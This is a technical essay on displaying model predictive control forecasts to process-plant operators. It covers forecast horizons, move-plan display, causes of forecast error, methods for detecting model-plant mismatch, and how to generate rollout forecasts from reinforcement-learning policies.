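A forecast can show where a CV will end up only if it runs until the plant has nearly settled. For the slow column temperature in the first section, a display that stops half an hour after the steam change shows a rise of about 1.0 °C out of an eventual 2 °C, with the line still climbing. The operator then has to extend the line by eye, which the display was meant to make unnecessary.

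Long horizons also have drawbacks. The far end of the prediction depends most on the assumption that nothing else will happen to the plant, which the next section discusses. A long time axis can also hide fast responses, because one controller often contains variables with very different speeds. On the simulated chemical plant in the Siemens guide, a response can take 24 hours to finish. A CV that settles in ten minutes would occupy less than one per cent of a 24-hour axis, so its response would look like a vertical step.

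The Elucidator lets the user change the time scale, which is probably right for an engineer. For operators it has a drawback, because the same forecast looks steep on one setting and gentle on another, and someone starting the next shift may not notice which setting the last person left. Two or three clearly labeled fixed horizons would give most of the benefit. On the shorter ones, a mark at the right-hand edge could show the value at which the CV settles, so that an operator doesn't mistake the edge of the plot for the end of the response.

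### Whether to show the move plan

In his answer on the Emerson forum, Heavner also warns that the time scale may be confusing because the move plan extends only part of the way to steady state.

A designer can stop the MV line at the last planned move or extend it flat to the end of the horizon. If the line stops, the blank space may look like missing data or suggest that the controller will switch off then. If the line continues, it matches the forecast above it, which assumes that the MV stays constant after the last move. But it also suggests that the controller will hold the steam steady for an hour, when it will actually replan every minute. A dashed extension with a label such as "held constant in forecast" is clumsy but accurate.

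A display can also leave the plan out, as MPCPro does. Operators who see the later moves change every minute may conclude that the controller is erratic. But including the plan is useful because the MVs often explain a strange CV. In the paper-machine example in the first section, the moisture at the size press went below its setpoint because a steam pressure elsewhere had reached its limit. A plan that runs up to a limit and stays there shows this in advance. The Emerson user also found MPCPlus, which draws the plan, much easier for online tuning, which suggests that engineers have more use for the full staircase than operators do.

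An operator's screen may need to show only the MV's next move, limits and steady-state target. With these, the operator can see what is about to happen and whether the MV has room left, without seeing the part of the plan most likely to change.

### Curve, bars or a single end value

A curve is the only format that shows when something will happen and what happens on the way. Suppose a temperature is at 80 °C, with a high limit of 83 °C, and is predicted to peak at 84 °C in forty minutes and then settle at 82 °C. A curve shows the crossing and its time. A single end value shows only 82 °C, which is inside the limit. Five bars show the crossing only if one falls near the peak, and an operator who doesn't know their spacing can't tell whether the crossing is twenty minutes or four hours away.

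The compact formats are still used because they fit where operators already look. *Understanding your user* (Husøy, Enkerud and Graven, 2013) describes visits by ABB researchers to five oil and gas sites in Norway and India. Two or three researchers spent several days in each control room. The operators were always doing several things at once. One might be filling a storage tank, starting up two wells and helping a colleague in the field test gas detectors, while monitoring the whole plant. An operator that busy may have time to notice a bar near a limit but not to study six curves.

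Morrison and colleagues also argue that operators often miss or ignore the information when it lies outside their normal workflow, then lose confidence in the controller, and end up switching it off or tightening its limits until it has nothing left to optimise. Their document is a patent, which has to present a problem for its invention to solve, and it gives no data to support the claim. But the claim is consistent with the first section's account of operators who abandoned controllers they did not understand.

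Bars are also the more conventional choice. Wåhlin (2009), in *Developing graphical user interface for a model predicative controller*, designed MPC faceplates for ABB's 800xA and found that the main challenge was to create new components that seemed intuitive and still looked and worked like the existing ones. Adding a bar beside an existing bar meets that requirement more easily than adding a new kind of plot.

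A console can use both formats, with the faceplate showing the end value for every variable and one click opening the curve. But nothing on the faceplate would prompt the operator to open the curve for the temperature that peaks at 84 °C. Morrison and colleagues put a dashed halo around a variable's icon when the variable approaches a limit and a solid one when it has crossed. A third kind of halo could mark a variable whose planned path crosses a limit anywhere in the horizon, and show the number of minutes until it does. This would take no more space than the existing icon.

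If a variable's limits are far apart compared with its normal movement, a vertical axis that includes both squeezes the measurement and the target into a nearly flat line. Elnawawi and colleagues note that users then have to turn a limit line off to see the curves move. Doing so on a forecast display removes the line the operator most needs, so it is better to zoom in and print the distance to the hidden limit as a number.

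### Whether a path explains the controller's choice

All of these formats show where the plant is going. Elnawawi and colleagues argue that trends alone don't explain why the optimiser chose that destination, and that users also need to know the controller's objectives, design and gains. Their main example, taken from Guerlain and colleagues, is a forgotten limit. Someone tightens the limits on a variable because an instrument is faulty, and nobody restores them when the instrument works again days or weeks later. The controller has less freedom and may compensate in other ways, perhaps by cutting the feed. In their illustration with two MVs, adding one limit reverses the direction of the best move for one of them. A predicted path would correctly show the feed falling but would not identify the forgotten limit as the cause.

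Even someone who knows the gains can be misled. Suppose that one more unit of reflux cools an upper tray and a lower tray by 1 °C each, and that one more per cent of steam heats the upper tray by 2 °C and the lower tray by 4 °C. The optimiser is keeping the upper tray at its temperature limit. If the operator raises the reflux by one unit, the controller has to add half a per cent of steam to hold the upper tray there. The lower tray's temperature then changes by −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1 °C, so it rises when the operator expected it to fall.

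Engineers use a calculation called partial pivoting to find such effects. They sort the gain table so that the MVs that are free to move and the CVs that are at their limits form a square block K₁₁. The remaining blocks are K₁₂ (the effect of the fixed MVs on the CVs at their limits), K₂₁ (the free MVs on the other CVs) and K₂₂ (the fixed MVs on the other CVs). The gain from a fixed MV to one of the other CVs, once the controller has compensated, is

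K₂₂ − K₂₁·K₁₁⁻¹·K₁₂

which in the example is −1 − 4 × ½ × (−1) = +1. Elnawawi and colleagues build their visualisation tools around this pivoted table and demonstrate them on industrial cases.

Their argument about trends of measurements and targets is convincing, and it applies equally to forecasts, since the planned path normally ends near the same target. But a gain table does not include time, so it cannot show that a temperature will cross its limit in forty minutes and come back. Operators also rarely used this kind of display when Honeywell offered it to them. Better displays of either kind may not be enough, because Husøy and colleagues think operators can have trouble understanding even a state-of-the-art interface. At the sites they visited, they several times saw operators take over from the MPC, steer the process to a more stable state by hand and then give control back.

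The predicted path seems to suit operators, who need it to judge whether they have to act and how soon, while the pivoted table seems to suit engineers, who have time to trace a cause. The "What If" button may give operators some of the explanation without the table. They can relax a limit they suspect, run the calculation and see whether the predicted path changes. This works only if they suspect the right limit, which is hard with a hundred variables. The Elucidator patent also includes a log of every limit change, with the old and new values, the time, the person who made it and, ideally, a reason. A list of the limits that currently constrain the plan, with the log entry beside each, would help the operator choose which limit to try first.

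## Why the plant departs from a model predictive controller's forecast

The plant follows the predicted path only if the controller keeps to its present plan, the model is right, no new disturbance arrives and the valves make the moves the controller calls for. These conditions fail constantly, and how an operator should respond to a wrong forecast depends on which one has failed. The operator often can't tell this from the trend alone, because quite different faults can produce nearly the same curve.

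### Replanning

Even with a perfect model, the plant need not follow the planned path, because the controller replaces the plan before most of it happens. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lecture slides drawn partly from a standard textbook, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A single number x is the distance from target, and each move u adds to it, so the next x is x + u. The controller looks two moves ahead and minimises

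½·[x(0)² + u(0)² + x(1)² + u(1)² + x(2)²]

From x = 1, the best plan is a move of −0.6 followed by one of −0.2, which takes x to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The controller makes the first move, and x reaches 0.4 as forecast. It then solves the same problem from 0.4, and the best next move is now −0.24. So x goes to 0.16 instead of 0.2, although nothing disturbed the process and the model was exact. In the first plan, the cost included only one value of x after the second move. When the controller solved the problem again, the horizon had shifted forward and the cost included two values after that move, so a larger move was better.

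The difference shrinks as the horizon gets longer. It can be large when a plan has very few moves, as in the earlier column example, where the path of a one-move plan continued to 84.46 °C.

On screen, replanning leaves the next point of each forecast correct and changes the tail. The record of moves confirms it. For a forecast made at sample k and checked j samples later, the forecast equation gives

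measured − planned = S(1)·δ(k+j−1) + S(2)·δ(k+j−2) + … + S(j)·δ(k) + remainder

where S is the step response and δ is the move the controller actually made at each moment minus the move it had planned for that moment. The terms in δ are the effect of replanning. If the remainder is close to zero, the model was fine and the controller simply changed its mind. A large remainder means that a disturbance arrived or the model is wrong. (If S itself is wrong the split is only approximate, but it is still a good first check.)

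### Unmeasured disturbances that keep changing

Bias correction assumes that whatever caused the latest gap between model and measurement will stay constant. Many disturbances change, and a steady drift is the most misleading to someone watching the screen.

In the same column, each extra per cent of steam eventually raises the tray temperature by 2 °C, and the temperature covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each sample. Deposits building up in a heat exchanger, where no instrument detects them, add 0.3 °C to the temperature every sample. Real fouling is far slower, but this rate keeps the numbers readable. At every cycle, the controller sets the steam to cancel the bias it has detected, so that the forecast settles exactly at target.

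The temperature rises at first and then stops 1.5 °C above target. At that distance, the steam cuts remove a fifth of 1.5 °C per sample, which is 0.3 °C, and the fouling puts the same amount back. From then on, every cycle produces this forecast:

| Samples ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C above target) | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Measured (°C above target) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
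| Error (°C) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.48 |

An operator who glances at the trend sees a temperature that is a little high and about to fall. An hour later the trend looks the same. The temperature never falls, but an operator looking at any single screen has no reason to doubt that it will.

Bias correction doesn't eliminate the forecast error, and it also makes the error harder to see. It starts each forecast at the measured value, so the predicted curve always joins the measured one. The old forecast would have shown a gap of 1.34 °C after ten samples, but it disappears when the new one replaces it. A console that draws only the latest forecast therefore doesn't show how far earlier forecasts missed. The one-step error is only 0.3 °C, which could easily pass for noise.

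The error on the trend also understates how wrong the assumption was. Over ten samples, the fouling adds 3.0 °C, but the controller makes further steam cuts that were not in its original plan. These remove 1.66 °C, leaving the 1.34 °C in the table. The extra cuts can help reveal the wrong assumption, because the steam setpoint drops by 0.15% at every sample while every move plan shows it flat after the next step. When the steam reaches its low limit, the cuts stop and the temperature climbs faster.

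In this example, the lasting offset equals the drift per sample divided by the fraction of the distance to the target covered per sample. If fouling were a hundred times slower, the temperature would stay only 0.015 °C off target, which is too little to matter.

Other unmeasured disturbances produce different patterns of error. A disturbance that arrives suddenly at the output and then stays constant causes errors only in forecasts made before it arrived. A disturbance that swings up and down, such as one caused by a cycling unit upstream, produces errors that change sign with the swing.

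### Wrong gains and delays

In the earlier column example, the first reading after the steam increase was 0.30 °C above the forecast. A constant disturbance, a new source of heat or a wrong model could explain this gap equally well. The gap would be exactly 0.30 °C if each per cent of steam raised the temperature by 3 °C instead of the 2 °C used in the model.

One reading can't separate these explanations, but the next few can narrow them down. The table gives the error of each one-step forecast, with the controller correcting its bias and adjusting the steam at every sample:

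| Cause of the first error | 1st reading (°C) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant disturbance on the output | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New heat source worth 0.75% of steam | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| True steam gain of 3 instead of 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fouling at 0.3 °C per sample | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The heat source and the wrong gain are nearly indistinguishable here, and would be completely indistinguishable on a noisy plant. They can be told apart when the controller later cuts the steam. A plant with the higher gain then cools more than forecast, so the errors turn negative, while a heat source that has already settled adds no error.

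If the model's delay is wrong, the plant follows the forecast curve but starts late or early, so the errors are largest just after each move and then fade. These errors can also cause bad moves. For example, if the steam takes two samples longer to act than the model assumes, the controller adds 1.5% and predicts 80.60 °C, but the reading is 80.00 °C. It treats the missing 0.60 °C as a disturbance and adds another 0.30% of steam, then does the same at the next sample. By the time the temperature starts to rise, the steam is up by 2.1%, enough to take the column to 84.2 °C. The operator in the first section made the same mistake by adding a second tonne of steam.

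If the model has the wrong sign for a gain, the controller's corrections push the CV away from its target. After each move, the displayed forecast turns back towards the target while the measurement moves further from it.

Forbes and colleagues attribute model errors to changes in feedstock, worn equipment and instruments, and new operating strategies. They also find that software that estimates delays from data recorded under MPC is not always accurate. Because most of the models are linear, a gain that was right at one throughput may be wrong at another. Some plants therefore switch between several models. Paper machines, for example, can use a different model for each group of paper weights.

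Bias correction works poorly when the plant changes its operating point. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) notes that the disturbance estimate at one state is no use at another because the mismatch differs, and that the estimate also lags. Forecasts are therefore likely to be worst during setpoint changes, when operators have the most reason to look at them. The paper proposes that the controller learn the mismatch from its disturbance estimates at past steady states and use it in later predictions.

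Companies that run MPC consider model error a leading problem. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data* (Kano, Shigi and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 305 applications in Japan. Low robustness to model error was the largest named category of general problems, at 26 per cent. Among maintenance problems, 33 per cent concerned how to respond when performance deteriorates.

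### Measured disturbances that change after the forecast

A forecast usually holds each disturbance variable at its present value. Suppose each 1 °C drop in air temperature eventually lowers the tray temperature by 0.5 °C, with a time constant of thirty minutes, and the air is cooling by 2 °C an hour. A two-hour forecast then ends about 1.5 °C too high, ignoring any correction the controller makes.

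The forecast for the next minute is almost perfect because the controller has just measured the air temperature, which will barely change before the next reading. The error grows along the horizon and follows the DV's own trend, so it may be negative every evening, as the air cools, and positive every morning. An engineer can confirm the cause by rerunning an old forecast with the DV values recorded afterwards. If the error disappears, the model was right and only the assumption about the DV was wrong.

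This is probably the easiest cause to fix. *Model Predictive Control* notes that predictions can improve if a model of the disturbance is available. That model could be a weather forecast for air temperature, or the upstream unit's planned schedule for feed rate. Without one, the console can at least label the curve "air temperature held at 14 °C".

### Valves, limits and loops outside the model

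An MPC's forecast assumes that flows will follow the setpoints it sends, which fails when a valve is fully open. Suppose the column is heading for 83 °C, but the steam valve opens fully and the temperature sticks at 82 °C. If the MPC doesn't account for the valve's limit, it keeps raising the steam setpoint, by 0.1% a sample in the column model, and at every cycle it forecasts 82.20, 82.36 and so on up to 83 °C.

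This is the fouling plot inverted, and the temperature trend alone can't distinguish the two cases. The steam flow can, because the measured flow follows its setpoint under fouling but stays constant as the setpoint moves away when the valve is saturated. A display that draws only the setpoint in its lower panel omits the measured flow needed to tell them apart. Plants can also include valve positions in the model. Three of the seven CVs in the Suncor controller described below are valve positions.

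The planned path may also change sharply when an operator tightens a limit, but the free response stays the same because it depends only on past moves and the present state of the plant. A jump in the planned path alone therefore points to a changed limit, target or tuning setting, whereas a new disturbance would shift both curves. With the forgotten limits that Elnawawi and colleagues describe, the forecast may be accurate because it already accounts for the limit, so an engineer who looks for a model error will not find one.

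If an operator puts the steam loop in manual and the MPC treats the flow as a disturbance variable, the forecast is wrong as soon as the operator moves the flow again. Opening an unmeasured bypass acts like any other unmeasured disturbance. Small marks on the time axis for changes in limits, mode and loop status would show the cause of many of these errors without any analysis.

Elnawawi and colleagues mention another sign, a steady-state target that bounces between limits. A model that no longer matches the plant can cause this, but so can a poorly conditioned gain table, a limit that someone has clamped, or a faulty instrument. The bouncing shows that something needs attention but does little to narrow down the cause.

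### Drawing old forecasts over the measured path

A display that hides how accurate its past forecasts were can be fixed by keeping some of them and drawing them where viewers can compare them with what happened. There are two ways to do this, which suit different people.

The console can keep a few complete past forecasts on the trend as faint lines, each starting from the measurement at the time the controller made it. In the fouling example, the measured temperature would be a flat line, and each forecast would curve down from it towards a target that the temperature never reached. An operator could see what is wrong without any statistics. With a delay error, the measured curve would repeat the old forecasts a few minutes late.

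Alternatively, the console can draw one continuous line showing, for each moment, what the controller had forecast a fixed time earlier. *Model Predictive Control* uses this format to compare corrected and uncorrected predictions. For the fouled column, a line of forecasts made ten samples earlier would stay flat at 0.16 °C above target while the measurement was 1.50 °C above it. This format takes less space and makes a lasting bias obvious, but it doesn't show the shape of each forecast. It seems better for engineers, while the faint curves seem better for operators, who probably need only one or two of them at a time.

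Either format needs care when the controller is in automatic mode, because an old planned path can differ from the measurement just because the controller has since replanned. The console can correct for this by rerunning the old forecast with the moves the controller actually made. It should also mark any forecast that became obsolete when an operator changed a limit.

Software can also run a simple test for errors that keep one sign on CVs that nobody is viewing. For example, it could take a forecast every ten samples and check each one ten samples later, so that the forecasts don't overlap. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of eight in a row sharing a sign would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 1 in 128. On the fouled column the errors always share a sign, so the test flags it after eight checks.

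With 64 CVs, as at the Burnaby refinery, a 1-in-128 chance of a false alarm on each CV means an average of one false alarm every two rounds of tests. Requiring twelve errors in a row with the same sign cuts this to about one every 32 rounds, but takes longer. Using one-step errors gives a result sooner. It also makes false alarms from sensor noise less likely, because a reading that is too high by chance raises the next forecast, and the next error then tends to be negative. The test needs a minimum error size too, or it will flag drifts of a hundredth of a degree.

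A run of forecast errors with the same sign shows that the forecast is biased but not why, since fouling and a saturated valve both produce such runs. Checking for runs can also miss a wrong gain in the model, because the resulting errors change sign whenever the controller's moves change direction. Sorting the errors by the direction of the preceding move would catch that case.

### Finding the faulty sub-model

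A controller with 20 MVs and 40 CVs can contain up to 800 response models, and retesting all of them would disturb production for a long time. Researchers have looked for ways to find the bad ones in routine data. Most of these methods start from the model residual, which is the measurement minus the model's uncorrected output. If the model for one MV is wrong, the residual should move with that MV.

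The controller calculates all its moves from the same errors, so the manipulated variables (MVs) move together, and an MV whose model is accurate can correlate with the residual as strongly as one whose model is wrong. In *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis* (2008), Badwe, Shah and colleagues therefore remove from each MV the part that disturbances or the other MVs can explain. They treat the residual in a similar way, then correlate what is left of the MV with what is left of the residual.

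In a simulated day of operation (1,440 samples), the controller's model had two gains that were 50 per cent too low, both for the first MV. Ordinary correlation gave coefficients of −0.63 and −0.62 for the faulty pairs, but −0.88 and −0.87 for the third MV, whose models were correct. Partial correlation gave 0.38 and 0.40 for the faulty pairs and no more than 0.08 in magnitude for any other pair.

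Badwe and colleagues then applied the method to a kerosene hydrofiner, a unit that removes sulphur, at Suncor's oil sands plant in Alberta. The unit's MPC had three manipulated, seven controlled and three disturbance variables, and had performed poorly since late 2006. Using 2,000 samples, the method identified two bad models, one from the reboiler outlet temperature to a pressure valve's position and the other from the reflux flow to a level valve's position. A separate team re-identified the models from the same data and found that the gain signs in the controller were wrong. The unit was operating considerably differently than it had at commissioning two years earlier.

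The method works only if setpoints or targets change during the data period. Without such changes, the controller's moves are only responses to the residuals, so the relation between moves and residuals reflects how the controller behaves instead of the model error. Badwe and colleagues expect the economic optimiser to move the targets often enough in practice.

Kano and colleagues use variable selection instead. For each residual, their procedure takes the last 40 values of every input and selects those that help explain it. If it selects many values of one input, that input's model is suspect. Because the statistics also pick up trivial errors, they repeat the selection while adding more and more artificial noise to the residual, so that only serious mismatches are still detected.

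The test used a simulated distillation column with six models and 700 samples. One gain was wrong by 50 per cent, another by 20 per cent and the rest by 5 per cent. The two models with the largest errors scored 5.15 and 0.93, and none of the others scored above 0.03. In a second run, one model had a wrong delay and another had a wrong time constant. These two scored 3.48 and 4.18, and none of the others scored above 0.18. The added noise mattered in this run, because without it the procedure selected 14 input values for one nearly correct model and only 4 for the model with the wrong delay.

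These simulations present easier conditions than a real plant. *MPC model plant mismatch detection through slow feature analysis* reports that conventional methods fail when disturbances are significant. Its method filters out fast variations before looking for mismatch. The method in *A Novel Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation Method for Model Predictive Control* assumes that the same limits stay active throughout the data, but an operator can break that assumption by changing one limit.

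For a display, the most useful methods are those that can tell a bad model from an unmeasured disturbance, since only a bad model calls for a retest. *MPC Performance Monitoring of a Rigorously Simulated Industrial Process*, by Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca, analyses the sequence of prediction errors to separate model mismatch from poor disturbance estimation. *Model assessment of MPCs with control ranges* applies a related diagnosis to a working controller on the fractionating column of a delayed coking unit in a Brazilian refinery. Its results are encouraging but cover only that column, where it reports that the method correctly measured the effect of the modelling problems and identified whether they came from mismatch or unmeasured disturbances.

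Most of this research is about whether mismatch harms control. Badwe and colleagues note that a very poor model may hardly affect performance, depending on the controller's design, and Ka proposes thresholds below which engineers can ignore a statistically significant mismatch. Those thresholds may be too lenient for a display. Even with a mediocre model, feedback can hold a temperature close to its target while every forecast of the temperature's path is wrong. Someone who approves a predicted-path display needs limits on forecast error as well as on control performance.

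Finding the fault can take a while. Forbes and colleagues describe monitoring at Saudi Aramco, which maintains more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities. Front-line engineers check basics daily or weekly, such as how often each controller is running, but reports on model quality typically appear monthly or quarterly. Retesting then adds to the delay. On one catalytic reformer it took about four days, much less than the original test, even with software that moved seven inputs at once. Engineers also have to work out what changed in the process before they can trust the new model. Until they install it, the console will keep drawing forecasts from the old one, so it should mark every CV that the faulty sub-model affects.

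## Producing a forecast from a learned controller

A policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs one action at a time, without the plan that an MPC computes. Brandner and Lucia (2025) note in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that the action therefore gives no information about future decisions, which is one reason such policies are usually hard to interpret.

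The action can also mislead when seen alone. Take the column from the earlier sections, at rest at 80 °C, with a target and high limit of 83 °C. Each extra per cent of steam eventually adds 2 °C. Suppose training has produced a policy that sets the extra steam to 1.5%, plus half a per cent for every degree by which the tray is below 83 °C. (A real policy would be a neural network with many more inputs.) Its first action is 3%, which would take the column to 86 °C if nothing changed it. An operator who knows the gain has good reason to switch the controller off. But the policy will reduce the steam as the temperature rises:

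| Samples ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature if the steam stays at +3% (°C) | 81.20 | 82.16 | 82.93 | 83.54 | 84.03 | 86.00 |
| Extra steam under the policy, preceding sample (%) | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| Temperature under the policy (°C) | 81.20 | 81.92 | 82.35 | 82.61 | 82.77 | 83.00 |

The last two rows are rollouts, which are simulated futures made by applying the policy step by step inside a model of the plant. The policy does not contain this model, and where the model can come from depends on the learned controller. The model's source affects what a console can draw and whether the drawing is related to the reason for the action.

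### Planning with a learned model

Some learned controllers are MPCs with a neural network in place of the step responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes one called PETS. Its networks learn from recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, an optimiser tries many action sequences in this learned model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and applies its first action. A console could draw a planned path and a move plan directly from this calculation. Running the same model with the actions held constant would give a free response.

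PETS could also supply an uncertainty band, which the MPC forecasts described earlier lack. It trains five networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and each network predicts a range of next states. To forecast, it starts many simulated copies of the plant ("particles") from the present state and moves each one forward with random draws from the networks. In one version, each particle keeps one network for the whole forecast. The spread among particles that share a network then reflects randomness in the plant, while differences between the networks' predictions reflect a lack of data.

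If half the particles settle at 81 °C and half at 85 °C, their mean is 83 °C, which no particle predicts. A few sample paths, or the full range, would be less misleading than a single average line. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data, so a narrow band may be unreliable in unusual conditions. Their optimiser also searches by random sampling, so the display could switch between two plans with nearly equal scores even while the plant is steady.

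Chua and colleagues tested PETS on benchmark tasks such as a simulated running robot. The method is not restricted to robots, but controlling a slow plant with sixty CVs is a different problem from the benchmark tasks.

### Rolling out a policy that learned inside a model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into an internal state, a dynamics network predicts how that state will change after each action, and a decoder turns the state back into sensor readings. The policy learns from imagined 16-step trajectories generated by this model. Once in control, the policy outputs actions "without lookahead planning", so Dreamer makes no forecast while it runs.

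All the parts for a forecast are there, though. Display software can start from the present internal state, apply the policy and the dynamics network in turn, and decode the result at each step. Hafner and colleagues did something similar with video. They gave the model five images of a maze or a four-legged robot, together with the full sequence of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. For a plant, the decoder would return temperatures and flows. (Dreamer compresses numerical readings with a logarithmic function, so the software has to reverse this before it draws anything in degrees.)

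With one sample a minute, 16 steps cover 16 minutes. The slow column in the first section has ten minutes of dead time and a thirty-minute time constant, so a 16-minute forecast would end soon after the temperature began to move. Software can run the model for longer, but the policy learned only from 16-step trajectories. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated the total reward after step 16 as a single number. The policy may therefore choose an action partly because of later rewards for which Dreamer never simulated a path.

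Not every relative of Dreamer has a decoder to use. *MuDreamer* (2024) trains a similar model without reconstructing the sensor readings at all.

### Plans that do not decode to measurements

MuZero, a system for board and video games, does plan before it acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, needed the exact rules of the game to search ahead, while MuZero searches possible action sequences using only three learned functions. The first converts the observation into an internal state, the second predicts the next internal state and the reward after an action, and the third predicts promising actions and the total reward to come.

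The internal state may not contain what a display needs. The original paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), explains that this state need not match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a planner for continuous actions, such as valve positions, that works the same way. It learns to predict the total reward that follows a sequence of actions and has no decoder. A console could draw the planned steam moves and perhaps a curve of expected reward, but it would have no tray temperature forecast to draw in the upper panel.

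Engineers can add a decoder. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on five games. It played Go and Gomoku slightly better than versions without one, and the effect varied among the three Atari games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also trained MuZero to predict observations, and found that this made the model more faithful without fundamentally changing the role of planning. According to *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), TD-MPC2 omits the decoder because recovering high-dimensional observations takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary for control. This is a good reason to omit it when the observations are camera images, but a weak one for a column with a few dozen readings.

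Anyone who wants a display should probably train the decoder along with the rest of the model. If the upper tray's temperature never affected the reward, the internal state may not contain it. A decoder trained afterwards would then output roughly a typical temperature for that tray, so the curve would look normal.

### A separate simulator for a model-free policy

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn no model of the plant, and only the policy goes into service after training. But a model usually exists. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* that, for safety reasons, such policies typically learn on simulation models, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on how faithful the simulation is. The same simulator can produce rollouts in the control room, provided that someone keeps it running and updates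 it as the plant changes.

If there is no simulator, engineers can fit one to plant data. Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, did this for a reactor simulated in Siemens' PCS 7. They fitted a recurrent neural network to data from 100 batches and scored candidate policies by simulating each one with the network. The policies adjusted the temperature setpoint of the existing PID controller. That setpoint stays constant in normal operation, so ordinary records would not show the effect of changing it. They therefore had to generate batches in which it changed at a random moment. An engineer who fits a simulator to a plant's archive to explain a new policy will often have the same problem, because the archive may contain no example of what the policy does.

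Hein and Labisch also warn that training can produce controllers that exploit errors in a learned model and perform well only inside it. A rollout in the same model would show the same misleadingly good performance, so a separately fitted model would be a better source for the display. Their remedy was to search only for policies that are short algebraic equations, which a process expert can read and reject. The best of these reduced the control error by up to 37 per cent in simulation. With a policy that simple, an operator or engineer can work out the reason for an action from the equation and needs the forecast only to see where the plant will go.

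### A policy that outputs a recipe

Brandner and Lucia address the lack of a plan by changing what the policy outputs. Plants usually run batch processes from a recipe, which divides the batch into phases and gives each phase some settings and a condition for ending it. Their example is a simulated polymerisation reactor with three phases and 14 parameters. Before the first phase, the policy outputs five numbers: the slope of the feed ramp, the temperature setpoint, two PID gains, and the total mass at which the phase should end. The reactor then uses those numbers for the whole phase.

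An operator can read the policy's settings for a phase before they take effect, and a console can draw the feed ramp and the temperature setpoint without a model. Predicting the reactor temperature still requires a simulator, as does predicting the end of the batch, which comes when 99 per cent of the monomer has reacted. The plan covers only one phase, because the policy chooses the settings for the next phase when the batch reaches it.

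The recipe policies were readable without performing worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. On 50 test batches, the three recipe policies broke no constraints and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a fixed, hand-tuned recipe. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies that set the reactor's inputs directly. Only 58 completed all the batches, and the best was slower than the hand-tuned recipe and broke constraints in 1.54 per cent of states. An MPC with a perfect model was the fastest. The approach suits batch plants because they already have recipes. A column that runs continuously for months has no obvious phases, so someone would have to define them.

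### Computing the rollout

A rollout repeats two calculations. In the notation used here,

a(j) = π(o(j))

s(j+1) = g(s(j), a(j), d(j))

where j counts samples into the simulated future, o is the input the policy would receive, π is the policy, a is its action, s is the state of the plant in the model, d is the assumed value of each disturbance variable, and g is the model. Hein and Labisch use a shorter version of the same pair, in which the policy receives the state directly. For a console, the full procedure at each update would be:

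1. Copy the latest measurements with their time stamps, the recent actions, the setpoints and limits, and the version of the policy that is in control.
2. Estimate the present state of the plant. If a measurement arrives late, start the model at the moment of the sample and run it forward to the present with the actions the controller really sent.
3. Subtract the model's value for each CV from the reading, and keep the gap as an estimate of the unmeasured disturbance.
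4. Give every DV a future, either its present value or a forecast, and put that assumption on the label.
5. Assemble the policy's input exactly as the live controller would, with the same scaling, filters and delays.
6. Evaluate the policy once.
7. Apply whatever stands between the policy and the valves, such as hard limits, limits on the size of a move, and PID loops.
8. Advance the model by one sample, add the disturbance estimate to the CVs, and store the CVs and MVs for drawing.
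9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 until the end of the prediction horizon.
10. If the model or the policy is random, repeat the whole run with new draws and plot the range.

The disturbance estimate must be added at every step of the rollout, because the policy responds to it. Suppose the thermometer on the column reads 0.30 °C above the model and will continue to do so. The policy receives the higher reading and cuts the steam, so the rollout ends at 83.15 °C. Someone used to MPC might instead run the rollout without the correction and then shift the finished curve up by 0.30 °C. That curve would end at 83.30 °C, doubling the predicted error. The correct rollout also shows the operator that this simple policy will never remove the remaining 0.15 °C error, whereas an MPC with bias correction would.

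Delays are easier to overlook and can do more harm. If the temperature reading reaches the policy two samples late, the policy keeps adding steam based on an outdated, lower temperature. The column then exceeds the 83 °C limit, peaking at 83.41 °C on the fifth sample. A rollout that omits this delay gives the smooth approach in the table above, which never crosses the limit. On real columns, the slowest measurement is often a composition analysis, so the software needs a queue that holds each simulated result until the real one would have reached the policy.

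Similarly, if the policy outputs setpoints, the model has to include the PID loops that follow them, unless it learned from data in which the setpoint was already the input. The policy of Bloor and colleagues itself contains a PID controller, and a neural network adjusts the controller's gains as conditions change. A rollout of this policy has to start with the PID controller's current accumulated error and keep updating it, because starting from zero would simulate a controller that had just been switched on.

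When an operator takes the policy out of service, the rollout no longer forecasts the plant's behavior. The console should then hold the MVs constant in the model and label the curve as the free response, for the same reason that an MPC display should do so in warm mode.

### Whether a rollout does the job of an MPC's planned path

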